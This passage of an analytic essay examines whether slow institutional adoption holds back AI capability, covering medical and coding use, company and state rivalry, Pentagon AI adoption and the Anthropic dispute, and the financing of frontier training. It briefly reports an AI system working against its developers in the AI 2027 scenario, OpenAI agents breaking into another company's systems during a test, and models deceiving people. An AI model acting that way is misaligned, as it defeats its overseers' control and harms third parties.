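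AI use can also spread quickly in regulated professions. In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Alexander, who is a doctor, finds the first figure believable. He and his colleagues often type in a treatment plan and ask the AI to check it for problems.

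The forecasters think this shows that official adoption is the wrong thing to watch. A regulator can block a medical device but can't easily control what a doctor types into a phone. Alexander thinks doctors' use of chatbots is a deeper use of AI than a sepsis score, and it happened because a chatbot is general enough to consult much like a junior colleague.

But the same behaviour fits Narayanan's account quite well. He argues that an AI agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being usable where mistakes are serious, and working without supervision. The doctor's chatbot has the first two, so the doctor has to supervise it. The doctor still decides on the treatment and answers for it, and the hospital works much as it did before. A figure like 76% also doesn't measure how often doctors consult a chatbot.

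Employers also have some influence over whether individuals use AI. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared workers in Europe and the United States and found that adoption was closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage the use of AI. This correlation doesn't prove that encouragement causes adoption, since firms that encourage AI may have more use for it. But a ban or a training course very likely makes some difference.

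Unofficial use also gives developers poor feedback. A doctor may reject a suggestion in the chat, but will rarely come back three months later to report how the patient did. A hospital that officially connected the same model to its records could compare the advice with the outcomes, if its patients and lawyers agreed. Without that connection, the developer may not see the outcomes even when most of the doctors use its model. This is one of the clearer ways slow institutional adoption could hold back application capability.

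### What software gives back to the laboratories

AI companies can tell much more easily whether their models helped with code than with other work. A programmer keeps the agent's change or deletes it, and the tests pass or fail, often within minutes. This makes frequent retraining like Cursor's possible. In other work, AI companies see the conversation but often not the job it was for. Bick and colleagues point out that in one analysis, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under editing written material, a task that belongs to the occupations of just 2.4% of workers. Most people edit as part of something larger, such as drafting a contract or writing up research. An AI company that doesn't know what the larger job was will find it hard to judge whether the edit helped.

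Programmers are also willing to pay for AI tools, and that revenue helps fund further training. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because an AI model estimated the salaries and partly because employers get most of the benefit from the extra work.

The coding agents that programmers buy are similar to those that AI researchers use, so improvements to one can speed up work on the next model. Anthropic's merged code increased eightfold, and Kwa (2026) argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled its researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. There is reason to doubt this, since the developers Demirer and colleagues studied nearly tripled their commits but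 released only 30% more software.

METR used inside access to Anthropic to try to settle the question. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusion that progress at Anthropic has sped up.

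## Rivalry between companies and states, and military adoption

A company that fears losing to a rival can try to train a stronger model sooner or deploy its existing model with fewer checks. Faster training raises capability directly, while hasty deployment raises it only if it provides useful feedback or money for the next model. Governments face a similar choice between paying for better AI and making bolder use of the AI they can already buy.

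### How fear of losing weakens caution

The forecasters expect rivalry to speed up both the growth of AI capabilities and their use. In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, the leaders of the top American project find signs that their best AI system is working against them, but they keep using it because a Chinese project is only a couple of months behind. A developer can spend two months on extra tests and stay ahead if its lead is six months, but not if it is one month. Laboratories also keep much of their progress secret, so each may think its rivals are closer than they are.

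A short calculation shows when a company would skip a safety test. Suppose the test lowers the chance of an accident by *p*, the accident would do damage *D*, and the company would have to pay a share *s* of that damage. The delay costs the company *L* in lost business. The test is worth the company's while only if

*s* × *p* × *D* > *L*

If the accident would do $1 billion of damage and the test lowers its probability by two percentage points, the test prevents $20 million of expected damage. A company that would pay for all the damage should accept a delay that costs $5 million. A company that would pay only a tenth saves $2 million by testing, so it skips the test. Rivalry makes skipping more likely by raising *L*, the cost of delay, because customers lost during a delay may never come back.

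### Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from cars

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments know how to fix this. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they note that American companies in clothing manufacturing, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation competed at the expense of safety. Other people bore much of the cost of the accidents, so *s* in the formula was small. Governments can raise *s* by making companies liable for harm. They can also inspect workplaces, or require labels that let customers tell safe products from dangerous ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI races to differ from sector to sector, and want each sector's regulators to handle the race there.

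Their modern example is self-driving cars, where they think safer companies have done better because they were safer:

| Company | Approach to safety, according to Narayanan and Kapoor | Position in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cautious deployment and voluntary openness | Best safety results |
| Cruise | More aggressive deployment and worse safety results | Had lost its licence and was due to shut down |
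| Uber | Notoriously lax | Had been forced to sell its self-driving unit |
| Tesla | Aggressive, with customers as unofficial testers, according to critics | Faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny |

Cruise is the strongest case, because losing its licence directly stopped it from competing. The general pattern is less convincing, because it rests on only four companies, and a company with better technology will tend to have fewer crashes and more customers whatever its safety culture. Tesla also started a robotaxi service two months after the essay appeared.

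Crashes are also unusually easy to see and to blame on someone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, regulators acted slowly, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms do. A laboratory that cuts corners when training a model is probably more like the social media companies, since outsiders may not find out for months that the model deceives people.

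Regulators controlled what self-driving car companies did on public roads, but the companies could train their software freely in simulation. So the car industry shows that governments can restrain a race to deploy, but it provides very little evidence about a race to train. Narayanan and Kapoor say they worry less about races to develop AI methods. That makes sense if harm comes from deployment, but it means their reply mostly doesn't address races that raise capability.

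They also argue that countries have little reason to race, because accidents mainly hurt people where the AI is in use, so a country with lax rules mostly harms itself. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race and which many countries restricted after a public backlash. But in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and an accident like that could easily cross a border.

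Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that American talk of a race with China concerned developing models, and that neither country was rushing to adopt AI carelessly. They found this reassuring, but it also suggests that capabilities could grow faster even if adoption is slow, because a race to develop models puts pressure on invention, the stage that depends least on customers.

### What leaving out the military costs the thesis

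Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explicitly excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a fair limit for a long essay, but it leaves out the case in which their own comparison predicts a race, since they note that there was a race for nuclear weapons.

Armies also weigh safety tests differently, because delay could lose them a war and no regulator can easily hold a defence ministry liable for its accidents. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, a later strategy for the Navy and Marine Corps repeats this judgement and calls for language models and agents on warships that must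 keep working when an enemy jams communications.

The evidence about hospitals and offices still stands, but the normal-technology thesis doesn't guarantee slow impact everywhere, because one very large organisation ordered to move fast might have drastic effects by itself. How serious this gap is depends on whether armies can adopt AI quickly when their leaders order it.

### Why armies usually change slowly

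The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. Carrier warfare required a lot of both, so most navies never adopted it and bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter it. Nuclear weapons were enormously expensive but required comparatively little reorganisation. Suicide bombing was cheap, but established groups such as the Provisional IRA didn't adopt it because it would have required too much organisational change.

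By this reasoning, a chatbot should spread quickly through an army, because it costs little per person and fits into existing jobs. AI that takes over part of a commander's role should spread slowly even if the software is free.

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) use the history of electricity to argue that a general-purpose technology changes military power through many separate uses, each of which needs new equipment, skills and routines, so the full effect takes decades. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. If AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the deep-learning advances of the early 2010s, its full military effect might not arrive until around the 2050s.

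Their dates also show how much the pace varied between uses:

| Innovation | First military introduction | Widespread use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914 | 14 |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | 1938 (German air force) | About 20 |
| Electric firing of guns in the British navy | Early 1870s | 1914 (about half the battle fleet) | About 40 |
| Modern submarines | 1900 | 1913 (all leading navies) | 13 |

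Ding and Dafoe include the submarine as an example of a narrower technology, which should spread faster than a general-purpose one. But naval radio took only a year longer to spread than the submarine, so a single important use of a general-purpose technology can spread about as fast as a new weapon. Even if a forecast for the 2050s is right, a few uses of AI could therefore become militarily important much sooner. Radio also needed equipment on every ship, while an army that already has the computers can give new software to thousands of people at once.

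Their other main argument, which matters more for capability, is that armies depend on civilian industry to develop general-purpose technologies, because these have far more uses in civilian life than in war. The naval officer and inventor B. A. Fiske complained in 1896 that most of the men who became good at electricity left the US Navy for civilian work. Before the First World War, the Russian army tried to promote electricity by sponsoring research, training scientists and becoming the country's largest buyer, but it still fell behind because Russia had no strong electrical industry. In 1914 the Germans could track its marching orders at Tannenberg, where they took 100,000 prisoners.

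Electricity is only one example, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, and armies have sometimes helped to start other technologies. But if AI resembles electricity in this respect, military demand will mostly follow the laboratories' progress rather than drive it.

### How fast the Pentagon has moved

In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. According to the AI Futures Project reply, the contracts are worth $800 million, and *AI 2027* had forecast such a deal for late 2026. The earlier date supports the forecasters' case, though signing a contract is much easier than changing how soldiers work.

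Hegseth's January 2026 strategy tried to speed up the military's adoption of AI. The memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, requires leaders of a few selected AI projects to show progress every month and have real users demonstrate the results within six months. Each service and command had 30 days to choose at least three projects of its own to follow them. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes this as an attempt to force AI through a department whose parts often act independently. China instead uses state-directed projects, competitions and purchasing to turn civilian AI into military tools.

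The results so far are mixed. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a website that would give more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI. Google's Gemini came first, and officials said other models would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on 31 August, a pace an official described as "moving at wartime speed" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

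People with access to a chatbot may still lack the best tools. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil didn't let this official build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. Another official refuses to look at any work that staff haven't run through AI at least once, partly to make them learn. These are only two anonymous accounts, but they fit Horowitz's theory well. The Pentagon gave people a chatbot within months, while deeper changes to how they work have been much slower.

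### The dispute with Anthropic

The same department changed suppliers quickly when it had to. Its chief technology official, Emil Michael, says it had relied on a single model, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using any AI it bought for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth gave the company six months to hand its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

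| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announced the break |
| March | The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 27 August | A federal judge in San Francisco struck down a designation under one law |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under another law by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

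In August, a judge ruled that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and also blocked the government-wide ban (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The appeals court's majority disagreed about retaliation. It thought the designation was reasonable because an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). In late November, the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, though Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

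The Pentagon did not wait for the courts before switching, and by 10 September, according to Michael, it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models. He has an incentive to make the switch sound smooth, but a little over six months is fast for a large bureaucracy. However, replacing one model with another is easier than adopting AI for the first time, because the users, data connections and tasks are already in place.

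The dispute also shows how military rivalry can put pressure on a laboratory's safety rules. Anthropic lost a customer for saying that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor usually give a similar reason for expecting slow adoption. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon had also asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Refusing less often makes a model more useful to an army, but doesn't necessarily make it more capable.

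Anthropic evidently didn't need feedback from its classified military work to stay at the frontier. It released Claude Fable 5 less than four months after the break, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the two models leading Epoch AI's index. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and that loss could still slow the development of later models.

### Drones and the war in Ukraine

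The Pentagon has planned to spend far more on autonomous weapons than on its chatbot contracts. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the administration proposed $54.6 billion for it for fiscal year 2027, according to Trimble, in *Debrief*. In July 2026 the Department of War's memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put this group and a separate drone task force under one manager. The Pentagon now plans to unite its drone efforts in an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The group's proposed budget grew more than 240-fold in about a year, but setting up the command will take longer.

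Armies adopt AI faster during a war. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* cites Ukraine and Russia as places where software that selects targets and directs force is already in use. Adoption is faster partly because people under attack will tolerate many more failed drones than a city will tolerate robotaxi crashes. Engineers can also find out within days whether a change worked.

This is strong evidence that deployment can improve an application quickly when people accept the losses, but weaker evidence that it improves general AI capability. A drone that can find a vehicle despite jamming doesn't need to write software or plan research, and experience from deploying it may not transfer to a language model that does. The war also shows that safety limits depend partly on politics, since the same failure rate may be unacceptable in peacetime but acceptable at the front.

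### Rivals who agree to limits

Rivalry doesn't always make governments less cautious, because each side has reason to fear the other's accidents as well as its successes. The United States and China began to act on this in 2026. After a summit in September, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

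US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained this promise. The incident channel is more concrete and could be useful if it stops one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

Governments made slightly firmer progress on autonomous weapons. On 21 November, after 13 years of UN talks in Geneva, they agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The US had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If everyone keeps to schedule, the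 Autonomous Warfare Command will have been operating for about a year when the experts finish.

These steps would limit what armies do with AI. A rule that a person must approve each strike wouldn't stop a laboratory from training a better model, and the two governments haven't announced a joint limit on training. The talks could still affect capability indirectly, because a government that fears its rival less has less reason to object when its own companies slow down.

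### Money, chips and permission

AI laboratories have received little money from state rivalry so far. The four contracts of 2025 averaged $200 million per company, while Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9–10 billion by the end of that year. Private customers and investors pay for nearly all frontier training. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which participants saw this reliance on private firms as both a strength and a weakness for the United States, because it speeds up innovation but a lead in technology doesn't automatically become a military advantage.

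Rivalry has affected chips mainly by changing who can buy them. Since 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions can hold back Chinese developers, but they don't create extra chips for American developers. They may also push China to build its own chip industry, and so increase the world's supply in the long run.

Rivalry probably contributes most to AI development by discouraging governments from restricting it, though this effect is also the hardest to measure. The American government has never required a licence to train a frontier model, and politicians can argue that introducing one would risk falling behind China. But many of them would oppose a licence anyway, so we can't tell how much difference rivalry makes. Concern for national security can also lead a government to restrict AI. In June, export controls took Anthropic's two best models off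 the market.

Competition between companies has a more direct effect on capability, because it gives each company a reason to keep its pauses short and its training runs large. That could change if governments decide that the best models will determine who wins wars. A tenth of the money proposed for the drone group would be nearly seven times the combined value of the four AI contracts of 2025.

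## Paying for frontier training

Customers and private investors pay for nearly all frontier training. Slow adoption could therefore hold back capability by leaving laboratories with less money to train new models, even if they had nothing more to learn from users.

### The argument from money

The argument has four steps:

1. AI capability keeps growing only if developers use more and more computing power.
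2. More computing power costs more money.
3. Investors will pay in advance for a while, but beyond some level the money has to come from revenue.
4. Revenue grows only as people and firms adopt AI.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI before they co-founded Mechanize, come closest to making this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor make a different one, about what developers learn from use rather than who pays for training.

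In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, a response to *AI 2027*, Erdil (2025) gave a median forecast of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. Erdil thought growth could become very fast once AI had automated much of the economy, because the extra output would pay for more chips, data and research, but doubted that simulated researchers in a single data centre could start this growth by themselves.

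There is good evidence that AI progress needs computing power. In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Besiroglu says that the past ten years of progress took nine or ten orders of magnitude more computing power, or eight to ten times more every year. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, a researcher on Google's Gemini models guessed that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing power. If that ratio holds generally, research speed is proportional to computing power raised to the power of about 0.7, so a laboratory that lost half its chips would still work at about 62% of its earlier pace.

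Erdil compares the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia with worldwide pay for work that can be done remotely, which Erdil estimates at about $20 trillion a year. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing by the same percentage each year. But since early 2023 its annualized revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that rate it would take about 250 years. Erdil expected something in between, partly because internet companies' revenue doubled every year during the 1990s dotcom boom and then grew about ten times more slowly.

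Erdil also estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per top-end chip, and that this figure had hardly changed since ChatGPT came out, even though models had become much better. If better models don't earn more per chip, revenue can grow only as fast as the number of chips serving customers. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett reject the popular view that AI will affect the economy mainly by automating research. If they are right, a laboratory that uses its AI only for its own research gives up most of the money it could earn.

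Erdil defines a software-only take-off as algorithms improving ten times as fast for several months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubles. He gives this about a 10% chance of happening within a decade, but admits that the arguments against it are "not very strong".

### How GATE models the loop

Epoch AI has built an economic model in which AI helps to pay for its own development. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop that runs as follows:

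1. Society invests part of its output in chips and in research on better chips and software. This increases effective compute, which is raw computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it.
2. Some of the effective compute trains larger models, which can do a larger share of the tasks that people now do for pay.
3. The rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks. Together with people, buildings and machines, they raise total output.
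4. Part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

Between a starting level of training compute *C*₀ and the level *T* at which AI could do everything, the share of tasks that AI can do is

*f* = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × (log *C* − log *C*₀) / (log *T* − log *C*₀)

where *C* is the effective compute behind the best model and *f*₀ is the share that AI can do at the start. Suppose AI can already do 10% of tasks and *T* is a million times *C*₀, or six tenfold increases away. Each tenfold increase then adds 15 percentage points. If *T* is only three tenfold increases away, each one adds 30 points. Nobody knows the true distance, and it largely determines how fast the loop runs.

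In the model, building faster also costs more per dollar of capital added. For ordinary capital, adding *I* to a stock worth *K* costs *I* + *aI*²/(2*K*), where *a* sets the size of the penalty. If *a* is one year and the stock is worth $100 billion, adding $10 billion in a year costs $10.5 billion, but adding $100 billion costs $150 billion. Chips carry a similar penalty because their suppliers can't expand quickly.

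According to Epoch AI's announcement of its *GATE* model (2025), investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the best investment for 2025 alone would have been $25 trillion. With the model's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The hosts of the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* say the figure astonished them.

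Several assumptions raise the investment figures. The model assumes that enough computing power eventually automates every task, even physical ones, without robots, and that data never runs short. A single planner makes all the investment decisions for society's benefit and, in the default version, knows in advance that automation will succeed. The potential gain is also large, since workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. When Potlogea and Ho had the planner expect a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and also weakened the apparent returns to research, the first year's investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, mostly because of the uncertainty.

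GATE supports the idea that output can pay for computing power and that computing power can raise output, but it doesn't show that revenue has to come first. In the model, most investment happens before AI produces much value, because the planner expects later returns. A real company has to persuade lenders and shareholders to fund the investment, and it can go bankrupt while waiting for returns.

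The model also can't show how much slow adoption matters, because it leaves adoption out. Potlogea and Ho use "full automation" to mean that AI is *able* to do every task, not that firms use it for all of them. GATE could show that slow adoption slows capability only if it included firms that take years to buy AI and investors who refuse to wait for them.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic both now have large revenues, but only OpenAI has an operating loss of comparable size. The table draws on Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*; Landymore (2026), *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*; Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*; and Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

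| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | About 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion, or about $13.5 billion with pay in shares | $0.6 billion |
| Latest fundraising | Still seeking $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion | Stock-market listing in November |

The revenue figures aren't perfectly comparable. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warns that Anthropic's accounting method makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that report net sales.

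OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. If it raises the $20 billion, that will cover a little over five months at the 2026 rate. Dina also reports that the major agencies haven't rated OpenAI's credit, which makes borrowing expensive.

OpenAI's plan depends on very fast revenue growth. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). It expects $35 billion in 2026 and about $105 billion in 2027. Revenue would therefore grow about 2.7-fold in 2026, down from 3.5-fold in 2025, and then speed up to 3-fold in 2027. Investors have reason to be careful, because Landymore reports that in October the company put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told them a month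 earlier.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but a loss in the third. It attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power that it rented at short notice, for much more than it pays under long contracts, and to $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but Nolan explains that most of this was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that can convert into shares.

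Anthropic's listing went ahead on 19 November. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier, the company expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each. It sold them for $83 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though Dina puts the amount at over $100 billion. The shares closed at just over $97 on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. By early December, the company's market value was about $1.4 trillion.

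Both companies have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it for computing. That total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. OpenAI has committed $750 billion through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). These contracts secure chips for future models, but they leave the companies with huge bills if growth stalls.

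### How long other money could fill the gap

The laboratories rent much of their computing power from larger companies. Anthropic, for example, has promised Google's cloud business about $121 billion. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. Their plans for 2026, which Fortune reported in October, total as much as $740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI.

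Spending would then have grown by 80% in a year. At that rate, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029, or between 3% and 4% of world output. To see who could pay, suppose the four companies' existing businesses bring in $700 billion in cash in 2026 and this grows by 15% a year. These cash figures are invented.

| Year | Capital spending | Cash from existing businesses | Left to borrow or raise |
|---|---|---|---|
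| 2026 | $0.74 trillion | $0.70 trillion | $0.04 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.34 trillion | $0.81 trillion | $0.53 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.41 trillion | $0.93 trillion | $1.48 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.35 trillion | $1.06 trillion | $3.29 trillion |

Profits from advertising, online shopping and office software can pay for data centres on today's scale while those businesses stay healthy, but not for 80% growth for long. The Next Web reported in October that Alphabet and Meta were already spending more cash than they brought in.

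Four very rich companies could probably borrow half a trillion dollars in 2027. Borrowing almost three times as much the next year would be far harder unless AI were earning a lot by then. Governments could help, but even the $54.6 billion proposed for the Pentagon's drone group would cover less than a month of the four companies' spending in 2026.

Lenders will also ask how much AI would have to earn. On this path, the four companies would spend about $9.2 trillion from 2025 to 2029. If what they bought lasted six years on average, they would need about $1.5 trillion a year to cover wear and replacement, before paying for electricity or staff. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion, so AI revenue might have to grow about 14-fold. That would take about two and a half years if revenue tripled each year, as OpenAI forecasts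 for 2027, and nearly four years if it doubled. Other companies also earn money from AI, so the gap is somewhat smaller.

Chip supply, as well as money, limits frontier training. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. When suppliers can't make chips faster, extra money mostly raises prices. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals suggest that it was shorter of chips than of cash in the summer of 2026. At the end of September, before the listing, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

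### Investors who pay in advance

Investors will sometimes fund a laboratory that has no customers. Sutskever told Patel in a November 2025 interview that Safe Superintelligence, which had no product, had raised $3 billion. He argued that the money goes further than it seems, because rivals spend much of theirs on serving customers and on staff who build and sell products. Still, OpenAI uses up $3 billion in cash in about 24 days. The example shows that a laboratory can do research without revenue, but not that it can train the largest models that way.

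Investors' expectations also affect how much money the largest companies can raise. Suppose investors think Anthropic will be worth $10 trillion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If they put its chance of success at 14%, they should value it at $1.4 trillion, ignoring how long they would have to wait for the payoff. If they lower that chance to 7%, the value falls to $700 billion, even if the company has lost no customers. Selling new shares worth 5% of the company's value would then raise $35 billion instead of $70 billion.

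This weakens the claim that money must come from revenue, but doesn't refute it. Shareholders who pay for future sales still want evidence that those sales will come, and revenue growth is the most obvious evidence. Dina reports that one investor in both companies told the Financial Times that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another" in value. Investors evidently distinguish between a laboratory that nearly breaks even and one that loses more than it earns.

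Slow adoption could also hurt investors' expectations less than it seems. If investors believed that AI would soon do most research, they might fund a few more years of losses. Anthropic said in a filing that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Investors therefore need some reason to believe that a very profitable product is coming, even if AI is not yet widely used.

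### A few customers who spend a lot

Revenue depends on how much customers use AI as well as how many there are. Rijo reports that about 250 customers each paid Anthropic over $10 million in the year to September, and about 11,900 paid at least $100,000. The company's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that the same customers spent roughly nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

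Anthropic's total revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter. If the retention figure covers all its customers, almost three-quarters of the third quarter's revenue came from customers it already had a year earlier. Much of the demand is for coding. Revenue from AI can therefore fund a great deal of training while most of the economy hardly uses AI.

Anthropic's growth also casts doubt on Erdil's claim that revenue per chip stays flat. If the world's AI computing power grew 2.5-fold in that year, Anthropic's share of it would have had to grow about fivefold for its revenue per unit of computing power to stay the same. It seems more likely that customers are now willing to pay more for what each chip can do.

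Coding can't pay for frontier training indefinitely, though. If the world has 30 million programmers and employers spend an average of $10,000 a year on AI for each of them, the total is $300 billion a year. That is almost three times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now, but only a fifth of the $1.5 trillion a year in the replacement calculation. Employers might spend much more if agents did the work of whole teams. Otherwise, the laboratories would need other industries to become heavy users too. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth has slowed from 144% to 47%, although 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year.

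### Getting more from the same chips

Better methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less computing power. The studies Epoch AI cites in the GATE paper found that the computing power needed for a given result halves every nine to 16 months. A laboratory that bought no more chips could therefore still multiply its effective compute by 1.7 to 2.5 each year, if it kept finding improvements at that rate.

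David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold each year. Prices can fall because of competition and better chips as well as better algorithms, so training doesn't necessarily become 13 times cheaper each year. Lower prices also reduce what a laboratory earns from each use. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, although increased use more than made up for it.

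A stronger objection, from Erdil, is that better algorithms themselves depend on computing power. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and many important improvements work only in large models. If chip supplies stopped growing, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too. More efficient algorithms therefore help a laboratory through a brief shortage of money better than a long one.

### When finance would slow capability

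OpenAI could run short of money first, because it needs new funding within months and has had to give investors more time to decide. Anthropic has enough cash to withstand a bad year, though perhaps not enough to meet all its long-term commitments. Google can fund its lab from advertising profits. So a shortage of money would probably change which lab leads before it stopped the leading labs from advancing.

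For the industry as a whole, the table suggests that revenue will become decisive around 2028 if spending keeps growing by 80% a year, or later if the companies build more slowly or revenue keeps tripling. It could become decisive at any time if investors lose confidence, which can happen faster than firms can adopt AI.

After a loss of confidence, the existing chips would still be available, and better methods would keep effective compute growing, but more slowly, as they would after a halt in data-centre construction. If chip supplies have been growing 2.5-fold a year and better methods multiply effective compute by a further 1.7 to 2.5 each year, growth without new chips would fall to between 36% and 50% of its earlier pace, measured in doublings per year.

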